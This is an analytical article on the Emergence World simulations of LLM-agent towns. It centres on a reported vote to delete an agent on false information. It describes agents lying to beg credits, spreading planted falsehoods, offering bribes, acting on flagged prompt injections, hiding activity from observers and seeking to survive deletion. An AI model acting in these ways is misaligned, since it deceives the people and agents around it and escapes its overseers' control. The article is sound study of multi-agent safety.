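# The Emergence World 2 vote to "kill" an agent on unverified information

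## How the simulated town works and how a vote can remove an agent

Emergence World is a computer simulation of a small town whose residents are all AI programs, or agents. The New York company Emergence AI built it to observe what agents do when they run for weeks without human direction. The company published results from a first season in May and June 2026, and from a second, called Emergence World 2, that September. In the second season, according to press reports, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and then voted to "kill" a fellow agent. One of those reports, a brief item titled *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, relays Bloomberg's coverage.

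The account of the event comes from press reports like this one, which is too short to explain how a vote works. The first season is much better documented in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which describes the town, its rules and its software at length.

An agent here is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and keeps a memory. The model on its own only produces text, so the software around it provides tools, which are functions the model can call by name, such as walking to the library, paying another agent or casting a vote. The software carries out each call and returns the outcome. Agents in Emergence World can act only through these tools. Even speaking requires a tool call, and the software discards the closing text that a model writes outside of one.

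At the start of every turn, the software assembles a new prompt, the text a model receives before it acts. The prompt lists the time and weather, the other residents and their locations, and the agent's own profession, relationships, memories and needs, followed by recent conversations. A language model retains nothing between turns by itself, so any information an agent has about its town must come from the prompt or a tool call.

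### The residents and their town

A "world" is a separate run of the town with its own population. In the first season, Emergence AI ran five worlds for 15 days each, all with the same ten characters. Four of the worlds each used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini). The fifth mixed agents running on all four models.

Every character has a fixed profession. Kade is a risk researcher, Mira a behavior analyst, Flora a resource strategist and Anchor a conflict mediator. The other six include an explorer, a scientist and an intelligence specialist. The profession shapes how the prompt describes the agent's purpose but doesn't limit which actions the agent can take.

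The town has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a public library, a police station, shops and homes. Its time and weather match New York's, and agents can read live news and search the internet. They have more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, and about 40 more appear when an agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. Up to 50 others depend on conditions such as the agent's location: agents use research tools at the library, file complaints at the police station, and draft proposals and vote at the town hall. The software enforces these conditions, so an agent in the wrong place cannot use the tool.

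An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Agents recharge at home by spending ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by pitching its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits to one another or steal them. An agent short of credits therefore depends a good deal on what the others believe about it, since they decide on both grants and gifts.

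Akkil and colleagues gave each agent three kinds of memory. The first is a timestamped record of events, which the software writes automatically and the agent can search. The second is a diary in which the agent writes periodic summaries that it can reread. The third is a set of relationship labels, one for each other agent, recording such things as alliance, conflict and level of trust. These labels appear in later prompts, so an agent that has marked a neighbor as a rival sees that judgment again without having to reconstruct the events behind it.

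Agents receive their older experiences and conversations as compressed summaries. Compression is practically necessary in a two-week run, but it could remove information an agent needs. A summary might keep another agent's claim but leave out the circumstances in which the agent heard it.

### How a claim can spread and what an agent can check

An agent can speak or whisper to another agent in the same place, or address everyone at once. It can also send a message to an agent elsewhere, which the recipient reads later. It can leave a more lasting record by posting on the town billboard, publishing a blog, adding a document to the archive or commenting on a proposal. When two agents are in the same place, one can also pass a stored memory to the other or ask to read one of the other's.

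When an agent shares a memory, the listener can see what the speaker has stored, but this doesn't reliably settle doubts about a claim because agents write many of their long-term memories themselves. If an agent has sincerely stored something false, the shared memory shows only that the agent believes it.

Hidden system agents, which also run on language models, handle part of the town's public writing. One reviews every blog before publication, checking its quality, its length and whether it has an illustration. This review is meant to stop agents from publishing filler, since blogs help meet one of their needs, called Influence. Another system agent writes a daily newspaper from the previous day's events, conversations and actions. A false statement made in conversation could reach the whole town through the newspaper, although Akkil and colleagues do not report testing this.

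For the vote, verifying a claim means checking it against a source other than the agent who made it. This is easy for some claims. Any agent can list the proposals, open one and read the constitution, so checking the proposal record should expose a false claim that a law has passed. Agents can also search the archive, and their prompts show each other resident's location and approximate credits, given as a bracket.

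The platform keeps a ledger of every credit transfer, theft and reward, which the researchers used afterwards to test what agents had said about money. The paper's list of the 60 most used tools includes none for looking up exact balances in that ledger. It also includes none for opening the complete log of every action, message and vote, which is kept in a database for the researchers. An agent who hears that a neighbor is plotting something, or said something ugly in a whisper, has no neutral record to check. It can ask the accused or a possible witness, or rely on its own memory if it was there.

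So agents have decent means of checking what the town's institutions have done, but poor means of checking what another agent privately said or intends. A case for deleting an agent could rest on either kind of claim. Checking also takes at least one tool call and sometimes a walk across town, while energy runs down. The voting procedure does not require agents to check any claim.

### From a proposal to a deletion

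To start a removal, an agent submits a proposal at the Town Hall, as it would for any other town business. The proposal has a title, a description and a category. Other agents can read and comment on it, and its author can revise it.

The proposal then goes to the Town Hall Administrator, another system agent hidden from the residents, which never acts on its own initiative. It checks that a new proposal is clear and doesn't duplicate an earlier one, asks the author to clarify if necessary, and keeps the proposal's status up to date (under review, awaiting vote, passed, rejected or implemented). Its job does not include checking whether the proposal's factual claims are true. A removal proposal based on an invented accusation would therefore meet both criteria if the accusation were clear and nobody had filed the proposal before.

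The proposal then goes to a vote at the Town Hall. If it reaches the threshold, the Administrator carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution, registering a new tool, changing a simulation setting, creating an agent or removing one.

Adding a tool requires more checks than removing an agent. When agents vote for a new tool, the Administrator checks that someone has supplied the code, a separate system agent reviews it for bugs and security problems, and the Administrator looks it over again before registering it. Akkil and colleagues describe no comparable step between a vote to remove an agent and the removal. The difference makes sense from an engineering standpoint, since bad code can break the platform in a way that losing an agent can't, but it leaves the voters as the only safeguard against a removal on false grounds.

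The simulation can also fail to carry out a proposal. In the first season's mixed world, the Town Hall marked a proposal to create a new agent as implemented, but the agent never appeared among the residents. The proposal record is good evidence of what agents decided, but the list of residents is a better source for what then happened in the town.

Agents in Emergence World die in two ways, from lack of energy or by a vote. When a removal vote passes, the Administrator deletes the agent from the simulation, which is what "kill" means in the headlines. An agent can punch another or set fire to a building, but the paper does not list violence as a separate cause of death. Deletion removes a particular character with its memories and relationships, but it does not affect the underlying language model. In a world where one model runs every agent, that model keeps running the others, including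 those that voted for the deletion. Akkil and colleagues class agent deletion as one of the irreversible changes a vote can make.

### How many votes it takes

The town starts with a constitution of five articles, the first of which contains the voting rule. A proposal passes when at least 70% of all agents vote for it, and the proposer automatically counts as a yes. A proposal fails once it can no longer reach the threshold.

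With N agents, a proposal needs T yes votes, where T is 0.7 × N rounded up to a whole number. The proposer's vote counts as one, so T − 1 other agents must agree. The proposal can no longer pass once N − T + 1 agents have refused. In a town of ten, T is seven, so the proposer needs six more votes, and four refusals block the proposal.

The numbers change as agents die, and because of the rounding they change unevenly:

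| Agents in the town | Yes votes needed | Votes needed besides the proposer's | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the table, "all agents" means all living agents. This is an assumption, because Article 1 is ambiguous, but the first season gives it some support. The mixed world ended that season with three agents alive, and its survivors got a welcome protocol implemented for a newcomer they hoped would arrive. If that happened after most of the deaths, as the account suggests, proposals cannot have needed a fixed seven votes to pass.

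The target of a removal vote is included in the count and, at least under the first season's practice, can vote. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a company post of May 2026, reports that the agent Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal. Her choice was unusual. If the target votes no in a town of ten, the proposer needs six of the other eight agents, so three refusals are enough to save the target. In a town of three, no removal can pass unless the target agrees.

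The threshold is 70% of all agents, including those that don't vote, so an agent that stays silent does not help a proposal pass. The proposal can still pass as long as enough agents have yet to vote, and Article 1 sets no deadline.

But a proposal can pass before every agent has voted. Akkil and colleagues write that in the first season's Claude world, proposals passed automatically once they received six votes besides the proposer's. Their log excerpt shows three measures that were each implemented after six votes. Under this procedure, the last three agents in a town of ten may never get to vote. If one of them is still at the library checking the accusation when the sixth vote comes in, the result will come too late to affect the decision.

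The description above follows the constitution, but the main text of the same paper describes the rule differently. There, an agent at the Town Hall drafts a proposal, which needs 70% approval from the "eligible present population". Read literally, this would count only the agents in the building. A proposal would need four yes votes if five agents were present and three if four were present. With four present, a proposer and two allies could therefore delete the fourth agent while the other six were elsewhere in town.

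In a town of ten, an agent who proposes a removal on false grounds must persuade six others under the constitution's rule, but possibly only two under the literal reading of the main text. The first season's logs support the constitution's version, since the authors calculate the figure of six from the 70% rule and the recorded votes match it. The two versions may also be compatible. Agents have to be at the Town Hall to vote, so "present" may describe who can vote at a given moment, while the 70% still applies to the whole town. That seems the more likely reading, but the paper does not state it.

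### What changed in the second season

The second season began on 29 June 2026. A week later, the French business site Journal du Net published *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with Emergence AI's chief executive, who also co-wrote the first-season paper. Nitta said that the characters and their roles were unchanged, with ten agents in each world. The agents had about a hundred tools and could still vote on laws, intimidate and hit one another, and start fires.

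Nitta described new models as the main novelty. Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese, and the French Mistral joined Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the introductory page of the project's code repository, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4 for the second season, together with a mixed world. The page does not confirm which models ran, because it presented a plan before the season started and did not include the three newcomers.

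The company also introduced what Nitta called "black swan events", or shock events, a change that bears more directly on the vote. These are disturbances that the experimenters cause and the agents have no reason to expect. The first-season paper had already described the platform's ability to produce them. Some target agents directly, such as phishing (messages that pose as trustworthy to extract money or information) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model will read). Others change conditions for everybody, such as a sudden shortage or an infrastructure failure. The experimenters can also have one agent go rogue, impersonate others or try to deceive them.

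Akkil and colleagues wanted to study both whether a single agent falls for the trick and how the rest of the town responds. Because the town keeps running, researchers can observe whether the damage spreads from agent to agent and whether the population notices and recovers. According to 华尔街见闻, the second season ran for 16 days in seven identical environments, and its shock events included phishing attacks and false information. A false story that the experimenters plant is therefore part of the design, and they can observe what the agents do with it, including whom they tell and how they vote.

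It is uncertain whether the second season kept the 70% rule. JDN confirms that agents could vote on laws, and 华尔街见闻 that they voted to "kill" an agent, so the second season still had voting and removal in some form. Neither the press reports nor the company's page on its plans for the season gives the share of votes a removal needed. Since the characters, roles and population size carried over, it is reasonable to guess that the voting rule did too. Even so, the number of votes needed could have been different, because the first season's constitution let agents amend any article by a successful proposal, including the one on voting, and a town that had already lost residents would need fewer votes than a town of ten. The documented requirement for a full town in the first season, six votes besides the proposer's, is therefore only a plausible estimate for the second.

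## What Emergence AI reported in September 2026

Emergence AI published the second season's results on Tuesday, 15 September 2026. The press account of the vote is a single sentence, which 华尔街见闻 ran in both a short item and a longer article. According to that sentence, agents in one of the company's simulated scenarios accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The longer article opens with the company's statement that agents lied, stole and voted to kill one of their own. It adds that the agents gave in to social pressure after the experimenters introduced shock events.

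The short item credits Bloomberg, and the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily ran a nearly identical text in the United States on 16 September. The accounts seem to share one origin, so together they support the story no better than a single report would. They also say that agents developed a shorthand human observers could hardly follow, tried to conceal their activities, and looked for ways to survive deletion when they thought humans might end the experiment.

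### Seven worlds or eight

The reports based on Bloomberg describe seven identical worlds, each run by a different AI. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026), published the same day by the news site Semafor, describes eight simulations.

Both numbers are probably right. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary published a week later, describes eighty agents in eight worlds. That is ten per world, the number Nitta gave in July. Seven worlds ran on one model each, and the eighth mixed the models. The American models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the three newcomers were Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. The Bloomberg-based reports seem to have counted only the single-model worlds.

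The missing world matters for the vote because it is the one where agents running on different companies' models could mislead each other. In a single-model world, all the voters share that model's weaknesses, whereas in the mixed world, agents running on several models would usually have to believe a false claim before it could win a large majority. The vote could still have taken place in the mixed world even if a report leaves that world out of its count.

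SmarterArticles also reports that the second season gave the agents a more developed economy, with a central bank, an attention market and a reputation system. The commentary suggests that agents with trust scores and a standing to lose have more reason to develop a vocabulary for trust. They may also have more reason to make accusations. A false claim can damage an agent's reputation score, and listeners can believe whichever agent has the better score instead of checking the claim. It is unclear from the press reports whether reputation played any part in the vote.

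### What the press reports leave out

The sentence about the vote mentions the false information and then the vote, which suggests that one led to the other. But it does not state that the information was about the target, or what the target had supposedly done. For instance, a false story about a credit shortage could have led agents to remove a neighbor they saw as a drain on the town, which would be a different failure from believing a false accusation.

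The press reports do not say which world the vote took place in or which models the voters ran on. The summary at the top of 华尔街见闻's longer article names ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the agents that accepted false information and voted. If agents running on both models took part in the same vote, it must have happened in the mixed world, the only place where they could meet. But the summary covers the whole experiment in a few lines and may name these two simply because readers know them, so it is not enough to establish which world the vote took place in.

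The press reports also do not say which agent first made the false claim or whether the experimenters planted it. They do say that the shock events included false information, so planting is plausible. The short item by 华尔街见闻 places the vote in a scenario that Emergence "designed", but the longer article does not use that word. "Designed" could also refer to the simulated town as a whole rather than to this particular story.

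In both versions, the false information came from other agents, but the experimenters could still have planted it by giving one agent a false story and letting it spread, or by instructing an agent to deceive the others. An agent could also have produced the claim without prompting. If the experimenters planted it, the vote is evidence of how a town handles a falsehood, but not of how often agents come up with one.

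Several other facts are missing:

- The press reports do not say how many agents voted for the removal, or how many lived in that world at the time, which would affect how many votes the removal needed.
- They do not say whether any agent objected or tried to check the claim. "Without checking" describes the agents that accepted it, and a minority may have behaved differently.
- They do not say whether the proposal reached the threshold or whether the software then deleted the target. "Voted to kill" could describe a completed removal or only the votes in favor of one.
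- They do not say whether the experimenters repeated the scenario, or whether the other worlds faced the same false story.

The last of these probably matters most for judging how worrying the result is. If the experimenters gave all eight worlds the same story and only one voted to remove an agent, the headline would be just as accurate, but seven of the eight populations would have avoided the mistake. If they tried it in only one world, there is no other world to compare it with.

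SmarterArticles reports that the experiment used more than 850,000 model calls, or over 10,000 per agent. The agents must have heard many claims, some of them false. Without knowing how many false claims they checked or rejected, nobody can calculate an error rate from one bad vote.

### Three explanations for the vote

The simplest explanation is that one agent passed on false information it had no reason to doubt, and the others believed it and voted accordingly. The mistake could have started with a planted story, a misread event or a memory summary that lost an important detail, without any agent in the town deceiving another.

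Another possibility is that one agent framed the target. The accuser would then have had enough information to know the claim was false, and perhaps something to gain, such as one fewer competitor for credits. This is not far-fetched, since the company reports that agents lied during the season, but the press reports do not connect any particular lie to this vote. The voters would have been just as misled as under the previous explanation.

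The claim may also have been a pretext. If most of the voters already saw the target as a rival or a nuisance, a doubtful accusation would have given them an excuse for a removal they already wanted, and they would have had little reason to check it. Better access to records might not have saved the target, since the voters could have found another excuse.

The word "accepted" fits the first two explanations somewhat better than the third, but it is weak evidence. An observer who saw agents repeat a claim and then vote on it might well write that they had accepted it, whatever actually caused their votes.

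Distinguishing an honest mistake from a frame-up would require the log of the agent that first made the claim, up to the moment it spoke. The agent was misled if its prompt contained the planted story and nothing that contradicted it, but it was deceiving the others if it accused a neighbor of a theft it had just committed.

Testing the pretext explanation requires evidence of what the voters wrote and did before they heard the claim. If the second season's agents kept diaries and relationship labels as the first season's did, the entries should show whether the voters turned against the target before or after the accusation. Earlier attempts to remove the same agent would also suggest a pretext. The town hall speeches would be much weaker evidence, because an agent could give the same speech whether it believed the claim or was using it as a pretext.

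Better still, the company could restart the world from just before the claim appeared, leave the claim out of some runs, and have a reliable source correct it in others. It would need several runs of each kind because the same model can act differently from one run to the next. If the agents kept voting for the removal in runs without the claim, the claim was probably not the cause.

According to SmarterArticles, Emergence AI has published interactive replays of each world and the configuration files for both seasons. The replays may show who proposed the removal and how the vote went, and the configuration files may show whether the experimenters had scheduled a false story. As of 23 September, the company had announced but not released the full transcripts of the agents' tool calls. Those transcripts are the most important evidence on whether the agents checked the information. If agents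 still acted only through tools, as in the first season, the transcripts would record any agent looking up a record or questioning a witness.

### Agents that noticed a threat and acted on it anyway

According to the report of the vote, the agents didn't check the information. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's 'run fast' splits the AI industry*, a newsletter issue of 16 September, cites Semafor for another finding from the same season, that agents flagged threats injected into their world and then acted on them anyway. These threats were shock events such as phishing messages. An agent might describe such a message as suspicious and still follow its instructions.

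If this was common, teaching agents to recognize bad information would help less than one might expect. Suppose agents notice a share *d* of the threats they meet. They act on a share *a* of those they notice and a share *u* of those they miss. The share of all threats they act on is then

*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *u*.

In an invented example, agents notice half of all threats and act on 80% of those they notice and 90% of those they miss, which is 85% overall. Perfect detection would lower that only to 80%. If agents instead acted on just 10% of the threats they noticed, perfect detection would cut the total from 50% to 10%. The benefit of better detection therefore depends on the gap between *u* and *a*, and the press reports do not give either rate.

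Linford interprets the behavior as optimization that takes the shortest path to an assigned goal, rather than a will to escape. That is possible, but given the agents' architecture, they may also have forgotten their own warnings. An agent could correctly flag a message in one turn and act on it several turns later, after the warning had dropped out of the summary in its prompt. The delay between flag and action would help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that flagged the threat and obeyed it within a single turn could not have forgotten the warning.

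This finding can't be assumed to apply to the vote, because the press reports do not say that any voter had flagged the false information. The two failures also need different remedies. Agents that don't check information need a reason or an obligation to do so. The software would have to block or delay the action when agents flag a problem but carry on.

### The company's interpretation and its commercial interest

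On the second season, 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' view that agents keep adapting as they interact with one another. The company had concluded from the first season that safeguards built into the models are not enough for autonomous systems in the real world, according to Mishra, who interviewed Nitta for the business site Verdict. It called for stronger guardrails based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software cannot break a stated rule. A separate Verdict article on the first season quoted Nitta as saying that agents given clear rules behaved very differently depending on their model, and in several cases broke those rules.

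Emergence AI sells much the same remedy. AI Engineer's *Emergence*, a company profile last checked in August 2026, describes a business that builds agents for large companies and software that coordinates them. The company combines language models with a formally verified control layer, which checks the agents' actions against set constraints. It licenses its agents and charges extra for customization. It builds on other companies' models rather than training large ones itself. In 2025 Russell AI Labs announced a $300 million stake in the company. By the time of the profile, Nitta, a co-founder, had become executive chairman, and Ian Eslick was chief executive.

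The company therefore benefits when the public concludes that other companies' models need outside control. This doesn't make the vote any less real, and the company also takes a risk by showing how badly groups of agents can behave, because it sells multi-agent systems. But it has a reason to put its most alarming episodes first, so the missing facts, especially the number of scenarios that ended without incident, matter more than they would in a report from a party with nothing to sell.

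The vote is also an awkward example for the company's argument. If the second season's rules, like the first's, allowed removal votes without any check of the claims behind them, a control layer that enforced those rules would have permitted the removal. The designers could add a rule that software can enforce, such as one that bars votes to delete an agent or requires a removal to cite an entry in the town's records. But software cannot prove that a neighbor was plotting something, so formal verification would restrict what agents can do with a false belief without preventing the belief itself.

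Emergence AI also uses its results to argue for longer tests. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that the company compares ordinary agent tests, which set short, separate tasks in clean surroundings, to exams. The company's researchers say the agents in their simulation committed crimes because they had time to develop distinct traits and behaviors.

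Whether the vote supports this argument depends on how it came about, and the press reports do not give the day of the vote or how long the agents had known about the claim. If a grudge had built up over two weeks, the vote would be a good example of what short tests miss. But if the agents voted within an hour of hearing the accusation, a short test could probably reproduce the episode, and the company could run it hundreds of times. Long runs are expensive to repeat that often. SmarterArticles puts the second season at close to fifty billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about six billion per world.

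### Reactions from outside the company

Many of the outside reactions concern the first season, so they are not evidence about the September vote, but they show how much a short account can distort. In June 2026, Shaastra (2026), a magazine covering research on AI societies, introduced the five original worlds by remarking that the result each time was chaos. Yet the company had reported that the agents in the Claude-only world kept to the rules, as Verdict noted. The single sentence about the September vote may leave out differences just as large.

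Linford, one of the commentators on the second season, worries less about malice than about accountability, and asks who can still follow the agents' conversations as they become harder to read. This concern also applies to the vote, because if humans cannot understand the debate before a removal, they will struggle to establish whether the voters believed the accusation, even with a complete transcript.

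SmarterArticles recommends interest rather than alarm about the agents' language, since the laboratory is analyzing its own environment and outsiders cannot yet repeat the analysis. This argument applies more strongly to the vote, because the press reports quote nothing from the accusation or the debate that followed.

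## What the first season's records show about lies and votes

A log would settle most of the open questions about the September vote, but results based on logs have been published only for the first season. Akkil and colleagues counted the agents' false statements, checked them against the platform's records and reported how each town voted. Their figures give some idea of how often agents lied in the same town, what they lied about and how readily they approved one another's proposals, though the figures can't show what happened in the second season.

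### Five worlds with one reported run each

The five worlds differed only in their language models, but their crime and survival rates varied widely. All ten agents survived in both the Claude and the Gemini worlds. In a May post, Emergence AI reported 683 crimes (punches, thefts and arson) by the Gemini agents and none by the Claude agents. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes, and all ten were dead within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but neglected their own survival and died within a week. In the mixed world, three agents survived the full 15 days.

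The company ran each configuration several times, but the figures come from one representative run per world. According to Akkil and colleagues, each world kept its general character from run to run while the numbers varied. They don't publish how much the numbers varied, so a reader can't tell whether 18 lies in one world and 12 in another is a real difference. The ten agents in a town also react to each other, and a single early fight can set off dozens more, so for most purposes each world is one observation rather than ten independent tests.

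The company also chose cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models for the first season because it had to pay for ten agents over two weeks, and the Grok model did not reason before answering. Flagship models might have behaved differently, as the authors acknowledge, and the second season used newer models throughout. The first season is therefore a better guide to the kinds of false statements agents make than to how often today's agents make them.

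Outsiders have had few ways to check the results. According to the paper, the logs and the raw records of votes and tool calls will be released, but in June 2026 the project's code repository still listed the tool-call data as "coming soon".

### How the researchers counted lies

Punches and thefts are easy to count because an agent has to call a dedicated tool to commit one. Agents lie in ordinary speech, so the researchers looked for lies in two stages. First, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds, in batches of 50, and flagged any that looked deceptive. It read diary entries and to-do lists as well as conversations. The researchers instructed it to ignore casual exaggeration and flag deliberate false claims about the state of the world.

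The researchers then compared every flag with the credit ledger, the agents' recorded balances, the proposal and vote records, and the action log:

| World | Flags | Verified lies | Declared experiments | Wrong flags | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

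In 32 of the 39 verified lies, an agent with unspent credits told its neighbors that it had none, was about to shut down and needed a credit. The Grok world's Mira held about 15 credits while announcing that it was dying and had no energy left. An agent's prompt states its balance, so Mira had the information to know that this was false, and it repeated the claim for too long for an outdated prompt to be the explanation.

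Some of the other seven cases are less clear. Genome, in the mixed world, tried to send a credit, but the transfer failed for lack of funds. Two seconds later, Genome said it had sent the credit. The researchers count this as deception, but Genome may have assumed that the payment would go through. The ledger is better evidence that a statement was false than that the agent meant to deceive.

The lies agents told when begging are relevant to the September vote because listeners could roughly check them against the credit brackets in their prompts, so an agent that claimed to be poor while holding 15 credits might have been easy to catch. The paper doesn't report how many neighbors paid, which would have been the first season's closest measure of how often agents accept a claim without checking it.

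The Claude world had the most verified lies and the fewest crimes, so "safe" should not be treated as a single quality. But the ranking for lies is fragile. The 29 Claude flags come from about six episodes, because one claim sent to five neighbors counts five times. The worlds also lasted for different lengths of time. The Grok world's four lies in four days and the Claude world's 18 in fifteen days are both roughly one a day.

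The classifier's daily totals show no deception flags in the Claude world for the first nine days, then 29 over the next eight dates in the log. A one-week test would have found no deception. This is only one run, but it supports Emergence AI's case for long tests more directly than the September vote does.

The 11 declared experiments are an oddity of the Claude world. Its agents had adopted rules that rewarded testable research, and some of them ran two studies in which they deliberately spread false claims to measure the town's reaction. In one message, Anvil told Spark to publish such a claim on a blog or the billboard. The paper sets these flags aside because whether a sanctioned experiment breaks a norm depends on how the norm is defined. The claims were still false, however, and the episode shows that a planted story in this town can come from an agent rather than the experimenters.

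### Why true accusations looked like lies

Outside the Claude world, the classifier raised 52 flags. Of these, 21 correctly identified lies, 14 were mistakes, and 17 concerned stories that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records. The classifier was therefore wrong on 40% of the 35 flags that could be checked.

Some of the classifier's mistakes were offers to buy votes, which may be improper but weren't lies. Others were true accusations. One agent in the Gemini world complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The ledger and the action log show that Anvil had done both, but the classifier labeled the complaint a fabrication.

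The paper doesn't diagnose this error, but the classifier's limited input probably contributed to it. The classifier received only the 50 actions in a batch, with at most 300 characters of detail for each. If the theft had happened a day earlier, the batch would have contained the accusation but no sign of the theft, and an angry accusation against a named neighbor could easily be mistaken for a smear.

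Town hall voters are in a similar position when they hear about something they didn't witness. The wording of a claim was a poor guide to its truth both when the classifier marked true accusations as false and when the agents in September believed false information. A safeguard that screened accusations with such a classifier could silence the victims of real thefts.

The audit also raises a question about the September report, because the press reports do not say how the company established that the information was false. It was certainly false if the experimenters planted it, but some of it may have been true if the company relied on a classifier without checking the records.

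The classifier also missed lies. Technical failures made it skip up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok worlds, and it was unlikely to catch an agent that misled others by omission. The counts are therefore minimums. They also contain at least one error, since the paper attributes ten of the mixed world's 12 verified lies to agents running on Gemini and three to agents running on Grok, which makes 13.

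### Three false claims, and an agent that never arrived

The researchers verified three further cases of misinformation about the town. In the Gemini world, a formal complaint stated that Spark had never stolen anything, which the ledger and the action log contradict. In the mixed world, an agent announced that a proposal had passed when the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier. That agent had voted on the proposal, and any listener could have looked up the result at the town hall. The third case involved a nonexistent agent named Lux.

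In the mixed world, the Town Hall marked a proposal to add a new resident, a "metabolic auditor" named Lux, as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The logs contain no call to the function that creates agents, so the Town Hall Administrator probably made the first false statement in this story.

The survivors then spent several days getting ready. They passed their welcome protocol and drafted an act to restore the town's founding history and archives. The tool registry gained an auditing tool with Lux's name on it, which agents used three times. Kade and Lovely, the two agents running on Claude, published a letter welcoming a fourth resident, who didn't exist. They wrote that a fourth resident would improve the town's Byzantine fault tolerance, its ability to reach agreement when some members lie or malfunction. In the standard result, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate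 *f* faulty ones, so three members can't tolerate any, but four can tolerate one.

This is decent evidence that a false belief can organize a group's work for days, but much weaker evidence that the agents were careless. An agent who doubted that Lux was coming and checked the proposal record would have found the arrival confirmed there. Lux's absence from the list of residents didn't contradict the belief at first either, because the agents were preparing for an arrival, but it should have made them suspicious as the days passed. They may also have been hopeful rather than certain, since writing a letter to someone who might come takes little effort.

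The paper labels a statement about a made-up agent as misinformation, but it doesn't quote the statement, identify the speaker or give the date. The label doesn't establish that anyone in the town lied, because the speaker may have seen the word "implemented" and mistakenly concluded that Lux existed.

The Lux case is a problem for any rule that makes accusers in removal votes cite the town's records. The software writes the credit ledger automatically, so a ledger entry showing a theft is strong evidence. But a language model maintains the status of proposals, and in the Lux case it apparently recorded something that hadn't happened. Voters who checked a claim against that kind of record could still delete an agent on false grounds.

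### What a 98% approval rate can show

Agents in the Claude world cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favor. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, counts all 332 as votes in favor, but 98% of 332 is about 325. Akkil and colleagues consider an approval rate of 55–85% healthy and anything higher a sign of rubber-stamping, although they add that the high number of votes suggests real engagement. The company is harsher in its post, where it reports little meaningful dissent.

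The voting procedure could account for part of the 98%. Voting ended at the sixth vote besides the proposer's, so an opponent who came later wasn't counted. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that every proposal had exactly one opponent among the nine other agents, and that the nine voted in random order. The opponent would be among the first six voters two times out of three, which gives 58 × 2/3, or about 39 votes against. The actual number was about seven, so early closing can't explain the near-unanimity unless opponents tended to stay away or vote last.

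The voters may have been careful even if they rarely opposed a measure. Revisions after comments could have removed some objections before the vote, and ten agents running on one model may also favor the same measures. Or they may have approved whatever came up. The pace gives some reason to suspect this, since the town passed twelve measures on its first day, which took at least 72 votes besides the proposers' own. One of those measures required all public research claims to be testable, but the town later produced the most verified lies of any town.

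The logs could help separate these explanations, because agents read a proposal and vote on it with separate tool calls. The share of votes that followed a reading would be a much better measure of scrutiny than the approval rate, but the paper doesn't report it. Even that share wouldn't show how agents vote when a proposal depends on a false claim, which is the most relevant test because approving 98% of proposals isn't a mistake if the proposals are sound.

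The other worlds show that disagreement isn't a reliable sign of scrutiny either. The mixed world cast the most votes, and its approval rate was close to 55%, the paper's threshold for gridlock. It still added 15 articles to its constitution and, according to press accounts, deleted a resident. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on any. They also told no detected lies, but they did so little before dying out that this is weak evidence of honesty.

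The sources differ on the remaining figures. The paper reports high approval in the Grok world, on a small number of proposals, while the company's post places the Grok and mixed worlds in the healthy range with Gemini's. Neither source explains the difference, so only the Claude figure seems reliable enough to draw conclusions from.

The researchers also looked for bought votes. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 explicit offers, but the audit verified only two deals across all five worlds. In one, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals. The other barely counts, because the recipient returned the money and never honored the deal. No bribe to harm a third agent succeeded. Agents evidently talk about corrupt deals much more than they complete them, so many offers and threats in a transcript before a removal vote wouldn't show that a deal had decided it.

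### Mira's vote for its own removal

The first season's most famous vote, in which Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, is described in the company's post but not in the paper. According to the post, Mira's diary called the act "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The post doesn't name the world, but it was almost certainly the mixed one. The Claude and Gemini worlds lost no agents, and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) also places the vote in the mixed world, with Mira and its partner Flora both running on Gemini, which matches the paper's list of agents.

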